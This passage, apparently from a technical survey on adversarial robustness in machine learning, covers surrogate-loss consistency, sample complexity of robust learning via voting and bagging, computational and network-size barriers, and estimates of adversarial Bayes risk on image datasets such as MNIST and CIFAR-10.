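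All three conditions hold, because g has zero robust risk and f has zero loss on unaltered data. But the adversary can make f misclassify only the point 3, so f's worst-case ρ-margin risk is 0.1, while g's is 0.99 because its scores are tiny. Training within H therefore picks f, whose robust risk is 0.1. The conclusion holds if the adversarial surrogate risk, rather than the ordinary one, has infimum zero over H.

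### Beyond zero risk

Zero risk is sufficient but not necessary for the usual losses to work over all measurable functions. We can relax this condition by choosing a different loss or by assuming less about the distribution.

Some losses work for every distribution. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, consider closed balls in R^d and continuous, non-negative losses that never increase and that tend to 0 as the margin grows. Such a loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution if and only if

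inf [½·φ(a) + ½·φ(−a)] < φ(0),

where the infimum is over all scores a. The condition makes indecision costly, so scores that approach the optimum must stay away from zero. No convex loss meets it. The ρ-margin loss does, and so does the sigmoid loss shifted to the right, 1/(1 + e^(t−τ)) with τ > 0, which Meunier and colleagues had proved calibrated and proposed as a candidate for consistency. At τ = 2, for example, a score of 0 costs 0.88 when both labels are equally likely, but a very large positive or negative score costs only about 0.5.

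For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed also show that the excess robust risk, R_U(f) − R*_U, is at most the excess surrogate risk. The loss is at least 1 whenever the margin is 0 or less, so the surrogate risk is at least the robust risk. Giving an adversarial Bayes classifier the scores ρ and −ρ makes the two risks equal, so they have the same infimum. However, the ρ-margin loss is flat for negative margins, so it gives no gradient on examples that the model gets badly wrong.

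Convex losses also work for many distributions with positive risk. Frank assumes closed balls, data with a density, and a loss that meets the same general conditions but for which the infimum above equals φ(0). Such a loss is adversarially consistent for the distribution if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy, as defined earlier. The proof also uses ordinary consistency, which the printed theorem omits. If R*_U is zero, adversarial consistency follows even without a density.

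Convex losses such as the logistic can be consistent even when the adversarial Bayes risk is positive. Suppose the two classes are equally common and normally distributed with the same variance. These losses are then consistent as long as the perturbation radius r is less than half the distance between the means, where the best robust classifier is unique. They are not consistent at larger radii. For example, take means −1 and 1, variance 1 and r = 1.5, and let the score be 1/n at the point 1 and −1/n everywhere else. As n grows, the surrogate risk tends to its optimum, but the robust risk stays at about 0.65, while a constant classifier has a robust risk of 0.5.

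Consistency alone doesn't determine how low the surrogate risk must be. In the 2025 paper on surrogate risk bounds, Frank supplies rates for closed balls and losses that satisfy the same general conditions. Suppose that after some attack that is optimal for the surrogate, the probability of label +1 given the altered input differs from 1/2 by at least a almost everywhere. Let C(η) be the lowest average loss at an input with label probability η, and suppose C(1/2 − a) is below φ(0). Then

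R_U(f) − R*_U ≤ 2.62 · [excess surrogate risk] / [φ(0) − C(1/2 − a)],

where 2.62 stands for (3 + √5)/2.

One of Frank's examples has two intervals at least 2r apart. The label is +1 with probability 1/4 on the left interval and 3/4 on the right one, so a = 1/4. The factor is about 5.2 for the hinge loss and 20 for the logistic loss, compared with 1 and 1.44 when the risk is zero. If the excess logistic risk is 0.01, the excess robust risk is therefore at most 0.2 in this example and at most 0.0144 when the risk is zero.

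The condition concerns the labels after the attack, so it can fail even when the original data determine every label with certainty. In the example with data at 0 and 1 and r = 0.6, the adversary can move the points so that both labels are equally likely. Frank leaves open which data distributions satisfy the condition when the risk is positive.

If the label probabilities after the attack come arbitrarily close to 1/2 but equal it with probability zero, Frank proves a weaker bound that depends on how often they are close to 1/2. For two normal distributions whose means are at most √2 standard deviations apart, the hinge-loss bound shrinks roughly like √(s·log(1/s)), where s is the excess surrogate risk. This bound worsens as r approaches half the distance between the means, and fails when r reaches it. It is not known whether any of these rates is the best possible.

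## Can a robust classifier be learned when the risk is zero?

If R*_U is zero, some classifier has no robust errors. A learner that could minimise a common training loss over the whole distribution would approach such a classifier. But real learners have only a sample, limited computing time and a model of limited size. Even if a sample contains enough information to identify a robust classifier, there may be no fast algorithm to find it, or no network of reasonable size to represent it.

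### Learning from separation alone

Suppose we know only that R*_U = 0 for balls of radius r, and we have no hypothesis class. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri ask which non-parametric methods then find a robust classifier. These methods label an input by a weighted vote of the training examples, usually giving closer ones more weight. Their criterion, r-consistency, requires that on r-separated data the robust risk tends to zero as the sample grows at every positive radius smaller than r, but not necessarily at r itself.

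The nearest-neighbour rule meets this criterion. Suppose the adversary moves an example x to a point z at most r − γ away. Examples of the other class are more than 2r from x, so they are more than r + γ from z. If some training example lies within 2γ of x, it is at most r + γ from z, so the training example closest to z has the right label. The robust risk at radius r − γ is therefore at most the probability that a new example has no training example within 2γ, which tends to zero as the training set grows.

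Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove the same for k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, as long as k divided by the sample size goes to zero as the sample grows. They also prove it for kernel classifiers, which weight each training example by a function K of its distance divided by a shrinking bandwidth, as long as K falls faster than any inverse power of the distance, as the Gaussian kernel does.

A kernel that decays more slowly can give a classifier that is accurate but not robust. Suppose 10 per cent of the data are at −1 with label 0, the rest are at 1 with label 1, and r = 0.3. Let K(t) = 1/(1 + t). With a small bandwidth, the classifier is right at both −1 and 1. But the adversary can move an example from −1 to −0.7, where the votes are roughly proportional to 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 for label 0 and 0.9/1.7 = 0.53 for label 1, so the classifier wrongly predicts 1. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use the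 same data with a kernel that is constant beyond a distance of 0.2, but that kernel misclassifies even the unaltered examples at −1.

Histogram classifiers fail too, although they are consistent without an adversary. They split the input space into ever smaller cells and give each cell its majority label, with a default label for empty cells. Let class 1 be uniform on [0, 1/4) and class 0 uniform on (1/2, 1], equally common, with all inputs confined to [0, 1] and r = 0.1. No data ever falls between 1/4 and 1/2. If the default label is 0, the adversary can push every class 1 example above 0.15 into this gap, so the robust risk stays at 0.2 however large the sample. In an experiment on two noiseless half-moons, the share of test examples classified correctly and robustly approached 1 for the nearest-neighbour rule but 0.5 for histograms.

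When the data are not separated, adversarial pruning can first delete as few training examples as possible so that the rest are r-separated. This applies the least-removal formula to a sample. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that the nearest-neighbour rule trained on the remaining examples is r-consistent for every distribution. Without separation or pruning, the usual conditions on k are too weak for the related goal in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*. If k grows too slowly, the vote among the k nearest neighbours can be wrong at a point near an example even when it is right at the example itself.

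These results give no sample size that works for every separated distribution. No other learner has such a sample size either, by the earlier argument with randomly labelled points.

### VC dimension and proper learners

A uniform rate requires a restricted hypothesis class H. The usual measure of its complexity is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way. For thresholds on a line, d is 1, because no threshold gives label 1 to the smaller of two inputs and 0 to the larger. For straight lines in the plane, d is 3. Without an adversary, H can be learned with the same sample size for all distributions if and only if d is finite. In that case, picking a hypothesis in H with the fewest errors on the sample is enough.

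Now assume robust realizability, R_U(H) = 0. The natural learner is robust empirical risk minimisation, which picks a hypothesis in H with the fewest robust errors on the sample. Adversarial training approximates it. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that this learner and every other proper learner, meaning one that must output a member of H, can fail even when d = 1.

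The construction takes 3n points with disjoint perturbation sets. For every choice of n of these points, H contains one hypothesis that outputs 0 at a single altered input near each chosen point, and 1 everywhere else. No two hypotheses output 0 at the same input. The VC dimension of H is therefore at most 1, since labelling two inputs in all four ways would require two different hypotheses that output 0 at the first input.

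Let every example have label 1, and let the data be uniform on 2n of the 3n points, chosen at random. The hypothesis that fails at the other n points has zero robust risk. A learner with n examples has seen at most n of the 2n points, and whatever hypothesis it outputs fails at n of the 3n points. It can choose a hypothesis that doesn't fail at the points it has seen, but each unseen point carries data with probability at least 1/2, so its expected robust risk is at least 1/4. Montasser and colleagues combine such classes for every n into one class with d = 1 for which no sample size is enough.

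The classifier that always outputs 1 has no robust errors here, but it is not in H. A learner that may output classifiers outside H is called improper, and Montasser and colleagues show that improper learners succeed for every H with finite d and every perturbation map. Their method combines hypotheses by boosting and needs about d·d*/α examples for a robust risk of α, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d* is the dual VC dimension. This dimension swaps the roles of inputs and hypotheses, so it is the largest number of hypotheses whose outputs form every possible combination of labels as the input varies. It can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for d = 10, so the bound can be exponential in d.

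Finite VC dimension is not necessary, however. In the earlier example of a circle with all rotations, H has infinite VC dimension, but under robust realizability a single training example is enough.

### Why voting helps

The adversary can exploit any weak point in a single hypothesis, but to fool a majority vote, it needs one altered input that fools at least half of the voters.

Montasser makes this precise in his 2026 paper by fixing one altered input φ(x) for each x before seeing any data. Classifying φ(x) correctly is then an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most d. A hypothesis that is robustly correct on its training sample also makes no errors on that sample in this problem. So, averaged over random examples, the share of training samples whose hypothesis is wrong at φ(x) is of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. This bound holds for every φ, including the one that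 picks the altered input where the most voters are wrong.

### Binomial bagging

In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. For any perturbation map, a sample of order

(d + log(1/δ))/α

is enough for a robust risk of at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. No smaller order works for every map, because ordinary learning, the case U(x) = {x}, already requires this much.

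Their method, binomial bagging, runs robust empirical risk minimisation on every subset of the n training examples and classifies each input by a majority vote of the 2^n resulting hypotheses. It is named for the binomial distribution of a random subset's size when each example is included independently with probability 1/2.

The proof bounds the number of leave-one-out errors. Suppose some hypothesis in H is robustly right on n examples. Example i is a leave-one-out error if the adversary can alter its input so that the vote trained on the other n − 1 examples is wrong. Let q be the number of these errors, and for each one let z_i be an altered input on which that vote is wrong.

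1. There are 2^(n−1) subsets without example i, and their hypotheses are the voters. At least half of them are wrong at z_i, which is at least a quarter of all 2^n subsets.
2. Averaged over all subsets, a hypothesis is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the points z_i. At least 1/16 of the subsets must then give hypotheses that are wrong at q/5 or more of them. With a smaller share, the average would be below q/16 + (15/16)·(q/5) = q/4.
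3. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label q ≥ d points in at most (eq/d)^d ways, where e ≈ 2.718. Some single pattern of right and wrong answers, with at least q/5 wrong, therefore comes from at least 2^n / (16·(eq/d)^d) subsets.
4. If a subset contains example i, its hypothesis is robustly right on that example and hence right at z_i. All the subsets that produce this pattern must therefore leave out the same q/5 or more examples. At most 2^(n−q/5) subsets do so.

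Comparing the last two counts gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

At q = 60d the left side is 4096^d and the right side is about 16·163^d, which is smaller for every d ≥ 1, so the inequality fails. It also fails for every larger q, so there are at most 60d leave-one-out errors for any n.

This bounds the expected robust risk. If we draw n + 1 random examples, train on n of them and test on the one left out, the chance of a robust error is, by symmetry, at most 60d/(n + 1). With d = 10 and 60,000 training examples, the expected robust risk is at most about 0.01. To get a bound that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri train a separate vote on the first t examples for each t from about n/4 to n − 1, then take the majority of these votes.

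Sometimes a single hypothesis in H can replace the vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the projection number k, the smallest integer of at least 2 such that, for any finite collection of hypotheses from H, some member of H agrees with the collection's majority wherever fewer than 1/k of the collection disagrees with that majority. A proper learner then needs a sample of order (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/α. For thresholds, k is 2 because the median threshold reproduces the majority. In the construction with 3n points, the majority of all the hypotheses outputs 1 everywhere and at most one hypothesis disagrees at any point, but no hypothesis in H outputs 1 everywhere. The projection number therefore grows without limit as n increases.

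### When the best risk in H is positive

For distributions that are not robustly realizable, Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that

R_U(f) ≤ R_U(H) + C·(√(R_U(H)·s) + s), where s = (d + log(1/δ))/n

and C is a constant. If R_U(H) is zero, the square root vanishes and the bound is C·s, as before. If R_U(H) is no larger than s, the excess over R_U(H) is at most 2C·s, so a small violation of robust realizability at most doubles it. For s = 0.0001, the excess is 0.0001·C when R_U(H) = 0, 0.0011·C when it is 0.01, and 0.0051·C when it is 0.25.

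A simple majority vote is too crude here, because even the best hypothesis fails on some of the training data. Instead, the learner computes the share of hypotheses that vote for label 1 at each input, averages these shares over the different values of t, and uses held-out examples to choose the cut-off.

The comparison is with the best hypothesis in H, so R*_U = 0 alone doesn't make this bound small.

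### How many hypotheses the vote needs

Voting over all 2^n subsets is impractical, but voting over a random selection of them is enough. Montasser's concurrent, slightly earlier paper reaches the same rate under robust realizability with only about d* + log(1/δ) calls to a robust empirical risk minimiser. Each call picks a random t between n/4 and n − 1, then draws t examples with replacement from the first t. The calls don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel, unlike the rounds of boosting. When R_U(H) is positive, his excess-risk bound is weaker than Hanneke and Shaeiri's by logarithmic factors.

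Montasser also shows that the dependence on d* is unavoidable for learners that can use H only through such calls. For every d and every sample size, however large, he constructs problems with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 in which some hypothesis in H has zero robust risk. Any learner that makes at most d* − 1 calls has, on at least one of these problems, a robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote of three hypotheses can be enough.

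With fewer than d* returned hypotheses, the proof uses a pair of inputs for which each returned hypothesis gives both inputs the same label. The target hypothesis labels one input 1 and the other 0, but the construction keeps the learner from knowing which is which. The adversary moves a test example to whichever input in the pair has that example's label under the target. Whatever labels the learner has given the pair, it is then wrong about half the time.

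This lower bound concerns specially built classes. For half-spaces, d* equals d, so the number of calls is modest. If each call is also fast, Montasser's method gives an efficient robust learner.

### When finding the classifier is hard

For some problems, a robust classifier exists but takes too much computation to find. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The paper argues against the second reason and shows that the third is possible.

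This result assumes that the data distribution belongs to a known family and that a finite set F contains a robust classifier for each distribution in the family. If these classifiers have zero robust risk, on the order of log|F|/α examples are enough to find one with robust risk at most α. When F is exponentially large in the number of input dimensions, the sample size is still polynomial, but checking every classifier in F would take exponential time.

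In the hard problem, the classes differ along a small number of hidden directions. Along these directions, the values for each class cluster around a different set of points, and in all the others both classes are normally distributed. The points are chosen so that many moments, such as the mean and variance, match those of a normal distribution. A classifier that uses the hidden directions can withstand large perturbations. An additional coordinate equals 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other, so a simple linear classifier makes no errors on unaltered data. An adversary that can change inputs by more than ρ makes this coordinate useless.

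Bubeck and colleagues prove that the problem is hard in the statistical query model. The learner asks for the average of a bounded function over each class and receives an answer accurate to within some tolerance, without seeing individual examples. Logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent fit this model. In p dimensions, on the order of p examples contain enough information to find a classifier that fails on at most 1 per cent of each class. But any learner in the model needs a number of queries exponential in a power of p, even if the answers are extremely accurate. The proof doesn't cover algorithms outside the model, such as nearest neighbours, although Bubeck and colleagues believe the problem is hard for those algorithms too.

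The adversarial Bayes risk in this problem is exponentially small but not zero, because each class has positive density everywhere in the original coordinates. Discarding the tiny part of each class that lies outside its own well-separated region makes the risk exactly zero. This changes each query's answer by at most a tiny amount, so a fast learner for the trimmed problem would also solve the original one, given slightly more accurate queries. Learning a robust classifier therefore remains hard when the risk is zero.

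*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) later constructed a problem that is hard for all efficient algorithms, not only those limited to statistical queries, under a standard cryptographic assumption. The problem has a robust classifier that tolerates perturbations comparable in size to the inputs themselves. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) gives more problems where robust classification is possible but computationally inefficient. All of these problems use artificial distributions, and Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn call extending their result to natural data the most important open question for their thesis.

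### How large a network must be

A robust classifier may also be too complicated for a network of moderate size. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) compare the size a ReLU network needs to fit a separated training set robustly with the size it needs for low robust risk on new data. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs.

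If the classes are at least 2s apart and the perturbation radius r is below s/2, a network with about N·p weights, up to logarithmic factors, can robustly classify N training examples in p dimensions. But for some separated distributions, robustly classifying new data requires a number of weights exponential in p, even when a hyperplane separates the classes and the perturbations are arbitrarily small.

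A simple construction shows how a linearly separable problem can require a complicated robust classifier. It starts with widely spaced points on a flat surface, labelled arbitrarily, and shifts each one slightly off the surface, upwards if its label is 1 and downwards if it is 0. The surface separates the two classes, but an adversary whose radius exceeds the shift can push every example across it. A robust classifier must therefore give each original point the label of its shifted copy. If a class H contains a robust classifier for every labelling, it can label the original points in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least the number of points. The number of such points can be exponential in the dimension p, while the VC dimension of a network is at most polynomial in its number of weights.

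In this construction R*_U is zero for every labelling, but for some labellings robust realizability fails in any class of moderately sized networks. Larger networks can achieve robust realizability, but d then becomes exponential in p, and the general sample bound grows with d.

Li and colleagues conjecture that networks do badly on new data under attack because practical models can't express robust classifiers, whereas Yang and colleagues blame training methods. The lower bound shows that some separated distributions need huge networks, but it doesn't show that photographs do, so either explanation could still be right for images. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface within the larger space, a network of size exponential in k is enough, though some such data do require exponential size.

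Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that voting might provide some of the capacity that a single model lacks, since a vote over many networks behaves in some ways like one larger network. They note that this similarity does not establish a formal equivalence.

### Gradient training

Even when a small robust network exists, training may not find it. Many networks can fit the same data, and a training algorithm's tendency to produce some rather than others is called its implicit bias. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, study gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on two-layer ReLU networks. Their data form clusters whose centres are nearly uncorrelated. They prove that gradient flow tends towards networks that are accurate on new data but vulnerable to small perturbations, even though robust networks that fit the same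 data exist. The accuracy and the vulnerability both persist when the network has far more weights than it needs.

Two accurate classifiers can differ greatly in robustness. In one example, the data are 100 perpendicular inputs of length 1, half with each label. The first classifier uses the sign of a score, which adds up an input's inner products with the class 1 examples and subtracts those with the class 0 examples. The score is 1 or −1 on the data, so its sign is always right. But the adversary can change all 100 inner products by 0.01 at once, which moves the input by only 0.1 and brings the score to zero. The second classifier is a two-layer network with a separate unit for each example, active only when the input's inner product with that example exceeds 1/2. It withstands any change shorter than 1/2.

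*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) gives a related result for two-layer networks, where the trained network is vulnerable even on its own training examples. Both papers concern ordinary training, whose loss doesn't reward robustness. Adversarial training does reward it, but continuing to train this way can lower the robust loss on the training data while robustness on new data gets worse. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether voting over networks adversarially trained on random subsets of the training data would reduce this overfitting. Their theorem doesn't settle the question, because it assumes exact robust empirical risk minimisation, which adversarial training only approximates.

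## Do real data meet the condition?

We can't check the separation theorem's condition directly on real data, because nobody knows the distribution that photographs or reviews come from. Samples give lower bounds on R*_U, and trained classifiers give upper bounds. For the best-studied image collections, the lower bounds are almost zero at the radii that researchers usually test. The upper bounds are low for handwritten digits but much higher for photographs, so the true risk for photographs could be negligible or substantial.

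### What a sample can show

Suppose R*_U = 0, and let S_y be the sets from the separation theorem. With probability 1, every example in a random sample lies in the set for its own class, and no two examples from different sets conflict. A single observed conflict therefore refutes the condition for the examples as labelled, including any annotator mistakes. If two copies of one photograph are labelled "cat" and "dog", R*_U is positive for that labelled distribution, even if every careful person would answer "cat".

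One conflict shows only that the risk is positive, but a larger number can give a useful lower bound. Let ρ be the adversarial Bayes risk of a sample of n examples, which is on average at most R*_U, as shown earlier. Replacing one example changes ρ by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far such a quantity strays from its average, gives

R*_U ≥ ρ − √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if we have to remove a tenth of 4,000 independently drawn images to leave no conflict, we can be 95 per cent confident that R*_U is at least 0.08.

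A sample without conflicts doesn't give an upper bound on the risk. For instance, samples from the parallel segments exactly 2r apart almost never contain a conflict, although the risk is 1/2. Even without such special geometry, a sample can't establish that the risk is exactly zero. If we replace one millionth of any separated distribution with conflicting examples, a sample of 50,000 misses all of them 95 per cent of the time. Limited precision is another obstacle, because a shift too small to measure can change the risk sharply, as in Kim and Kwon's three-point example.

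### Distances between classes in image collections

Yang and colleagues measured the gaps between classes in four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine classes of photographs from ImageNet). They scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1 and took the largest difference in any pixel value as the distance between two images. For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label.

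| Collection | Usual radius | Smallest gap within training set | Smallest gap from test to training set | Critical radius of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The last column is half the smallest training gap. It exceeds the usual radius in every row, by a factor of 18 for Restricted ImageNet but only 1.5 for SVHN.

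The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images. One SVHN image occurs twice in the training set, labelled once as 1 and once as 5. The two closest remaining images are also labelled 5 and 1, and the 1 is clearly a mistake. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 images to get the gap of 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet, three images occur twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other training images are very noisy.

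With the duplicates left in, the smallest gap is zero. If we treat the images as independent draws, the duplicates show that the condition fails at every radius, including r = 0. But they add little to the risk. By the least-removal formula, the SVHN training set has an adversarial Bayes risk between 1/73,257 and 3/73,257 at the usual radius, or at most about 0.004 per cent. For Restricted ImageNet, removing at most eight of 257,748 images is enough, so the risk is at most about 0.003 per cent. Both samples fail the exact condition but meet a version that allows a tiny positive risk.

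The smallest gap also depends on how many pairs we compare. In MNIST, the 60,000 training images form about 1.8 billion pairs, while comparing the 10,000 test images with them gives 0.6 billion. In all four collections, the test-to-training comparison involves fewer pairs and gives the larger gap. More images would probably bring the classes closer, but we can't tell from the table how small the gap would get.

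Images can also look separated just because there are few of them in a very large space. If we gave every image one of ten labels at random, no classifier could have an error rate below 0.9, but the smallest gap would be positive as long as no image occurred twice. Yang and colleagues ran this comparison and found smaller gaps with random labels than with the original ones. The closest pairs of real images therefore tend to share a label. This is evidence of real structure, but not of a minimum distance in the whole population.

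Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, whereas their theorem is about supports. They argue that even if the supports come close, the close images must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. That may not follow, because close pairs can be rare even when close images are not, as on the parallel segments.

### The lowest possible loss as the radius grows

Bhagoji and colleagues used the matching method described earlier to measure the optimum on a sample at a range of radii. From each dataset, they took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7. These classes are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), and cats and horses in CIFAR-10.

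When the adversary could change each pixel by up to r, the optimum for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was zero at almost every radius tested, then 1/2 at r = 0.5. At that radius the adversary can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so the optimum would be 1/2 for any two equally common classes of images. For cats and horses, the optimum became positive only after r = 0.2, about twice the critical radius in the table above for the whole CIFAR-10 training set. The whole set has more classes and more images, so there are more chances of a close pair.

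When Euclidean distance limited the adversary's changes, the best classifier's error rose more gradually as the limit grew. The changes had to be much larger on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets before the best classifier did no better than guessing. Bhagoji and colleagues take this to mean that CIFAR-10's classes are better separated. Part of the difference is due to image size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and an MNIST image has 784, so changing every value by the same amount gives a Euclidean distance about twice as large in CIFAR-10.

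Adversarial training nevertheless broke down earliest on CIFAR-10, where it stopped converging beyond a radius of 1.5, compared with 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST. Bhagoji and colleagues tested the networks on the same images they used to compute the optimum, so unfamiliar test data cannot explain the gap between the networks and the optimum.

In 2023, Dai and colleagues extended the measurements to more classes, also with Euclidean limits on the perturbations. For 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, adversarial training did not reduce the loss much below 0.6 at a radius where the optimal loss was close to zero. They attribute the gap either to the limits of the network or to the optimisation, and note that it is much larger than in earlier work with two classes.

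They bounded the optimum for all ten classes on the full training sets. The optimum was zero on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at every radius up to 2 that they compared with certified models. At radius 3, CIFAR-10 had about 3 million conflicting triples and 10 million conflicting groups of four, so its critical radius in Euclidean distance is between 2 and 3. Including these groups did not change the lower bound computed from pairs alone. A conflicting triple has no effect if the optimal classifier already gets two of its three examples wrong under attack.

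Their upper bound on the optimum rose sharply starting at a radius of about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, and the optimum is much less certain beyond those radii. All these values are for fixed sets of training images, so they can support the claim that a population's risk is positive but not that it is zero.

### Upper bounds from trained classifiers

We can use a trained classifier's robust risk as an upper bound on R*_U if we measure it on images the classifier has not seen and can guarantee that no permitted change causes more errors than we counted. Certification methods provide this guarantee by proving, for each image they certify, that no permitted change alters the prediction. Dai and colleagues compare the best certified models on a leaderboard of the time with the optimum on the training images.

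| Collection | Euclidean radius | Optimum on training images | Best certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0 | 0.27 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Apart from sampling error, the adversarial Bayes risk of MNIST at radius 1.52 is therefore at most 0.27. For CIFAR-10 at radius 2, the upper bound is 0.8, only slightly below the 0.9 risk of a constant classifier.

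Tests with actual attacks give lower error rates, but these are upper bounds on the adversarial Bayes risk R*_U only if the attack succeeds on nearly every image that an allowed change could cause the network to misclassify. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the best network of Yang and colleagues classified 98.7 per cent of test images correctly under a ten-step gradient attack. If the attack met that condition, R*_U in this setting is at most about 0.013.

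CIFAR-10 is much harder. The usual test allows changes of 8/255, or about 0.031, per pixel and uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised the best accuracy on this test from 71 to 74 per cent by training on 300 million synthetic images (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). Accuracy on unaltered images is close to 100 per cent. The 74 per cent result suggests that R*_U is at most about 0.26 at this radius, while the training images show no conflict.

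Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how far larger networks and more data could go. They trained networks of different sizes and fitted the adversarial loss by a formula of the form

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. In their full version, B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. E is the loss that remains as N and D grow without limit. Converted to accuracy, the fit levels off at about 90 per cent even with perfectly realistic training images. Matching human accuracy, which they also estimate at about 90 per cent, would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors they considered.

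They conclude that perfect robustness is impossible on this benchmark. But the fitted E describes one type of network and one training method, and R*_U depends on neither, so E alone does not support this conclusion. Another design might level off at a different value, and 90 per cent is well beyond the accuracies from which they extrapolate.

Yang and colleagues trained networks with access to the test images. These networks reached at least 99.9 per cent accuracy under attack on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 at the usual radii. This gives no upper bound on R*_U, because the networks were tested on images used in their training, but it shows that standard networks can represent a function that is robust on thousands of real images at once.

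### Classes that meet

There is a simple theoretical reason to doubt that R*_U is exactly zero. Suppose the perturbation sets are balls of radius r in R^d and the supports of the classes together form a connected set, meaning it can't be split into two disjoint, non-empty closed sets. Then R*_r is positive for every r > 0. If it were zero, the supports would be at least 2r apart, so one class's support and the union of the others would form such a split.

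Handwriting may well satisfy this condition. A 4 turns into a 9 as the writer closes the top, so the two classes touch if people produce every shape in between. Photographs of a cat and a dog both approach a black image as the light fades, so a distribution with every level of exposure would also have connected classes. A curated collection, however, leaves out pictures that are too dark to recognise.

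Digital images take only finitely many values, so their support is never connected, but a version of the argument still works. Suppose the adversary can change each pixel by up to 8 of the 255 grey levels, and some chain of possible images leads from a cat to a dog without changing any pixel by more than 16 levels per step. The label changes somewhere along the chain, and the images on either side of that step conflict. If both images have positive probability, every classifier fails with positive probability. The dimming photographs form such a chain, because 16 steps are enough to turn any image black.

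A positive risk may still be too small to matter. For example, let the inputs lie between −1 and 1 with density (5/2)x^4, and let the label be 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x. The support is connected, so R*_r is positive for every r > 0. But a threshold at 0 fails only on examples within r of 0, which make up a fraction r^5 of the distribution, or one example in 100,000 at r = 0.1.

The share of data near the boundary is therefore more informative than whether the classes touch. Chowdhury and Urner measure this share with the margin rate described earlier, here r^5. For deterministic labels, they prove that the best standard classifier and any best robust classifier disagree on at most that share of the data. They show that agreement can drop sharply if the radius is slightly too large. For instance, with two equally common point masses, a constant classifier becomes optimal just beyond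 the critical radius, and it disagrees with the accurate classifier on half of the data.

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) derives lower bounds on the rise from R* to R*_U in the worst case over a family of distributions. Two numbers describe the family. The smoothness β limits how abruptly the probability η(x) of label 1 can change in the least smooth direction, and a margin exponent κ limits how much data has η(x) close to 1/2. When κβ is below 1, the worst-case rise is at least of order

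r^(β(1 + κ)/(1 + β)).

When κβ is above 1, this term is at least of order r. With β = 1 and κ = 1/2, the exponent of r is 3/4, so reducing the radius by a factor of 16 reduces the term only by a factor of 8. Extra smoothness in the other directions can help a learner but does not change the order of the term. Once r is large enough compared with the sample size, the term dominates the error from limited data, so collecting more examples helps little. These bounds are for the worst distribution in the family, and the error may be much smaller for a particular set of photographs.

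### Concentration in high dimensions

High-dimensional geometry can make the adversarial Bayes risk large even when the adversary can make only small changes. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in p dimensions, two equally common classes divide the sphere in any way, and the adversary can move each input by a Euclidean distance of at most r.

A classifier can be robustly right on a part of class 0 and a part of class 1 only if the two parts are more than 2r apart. Among sets of a given size on a sphere, a round cap has the smallest neighbourhood (Lévy's isoperimetric inequality), so the two parts can be largest in total if they are caps around opposite poles. For large p, the height of a random point multiplied by √p is approximately standard normal. The caps then contain shares of about Q(s) and Q(t), where Q is the normal tail probability used earlier and s + t = 2r√p. Neither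 share can exceed 1/2, so s and t are not negative. On that range Q is convex, which makes the sum largest when s or t is 0. The total is then 1/2 + Q(2r√p), so approximately

R*_r ≥ 1/2 − Q(2r√p).

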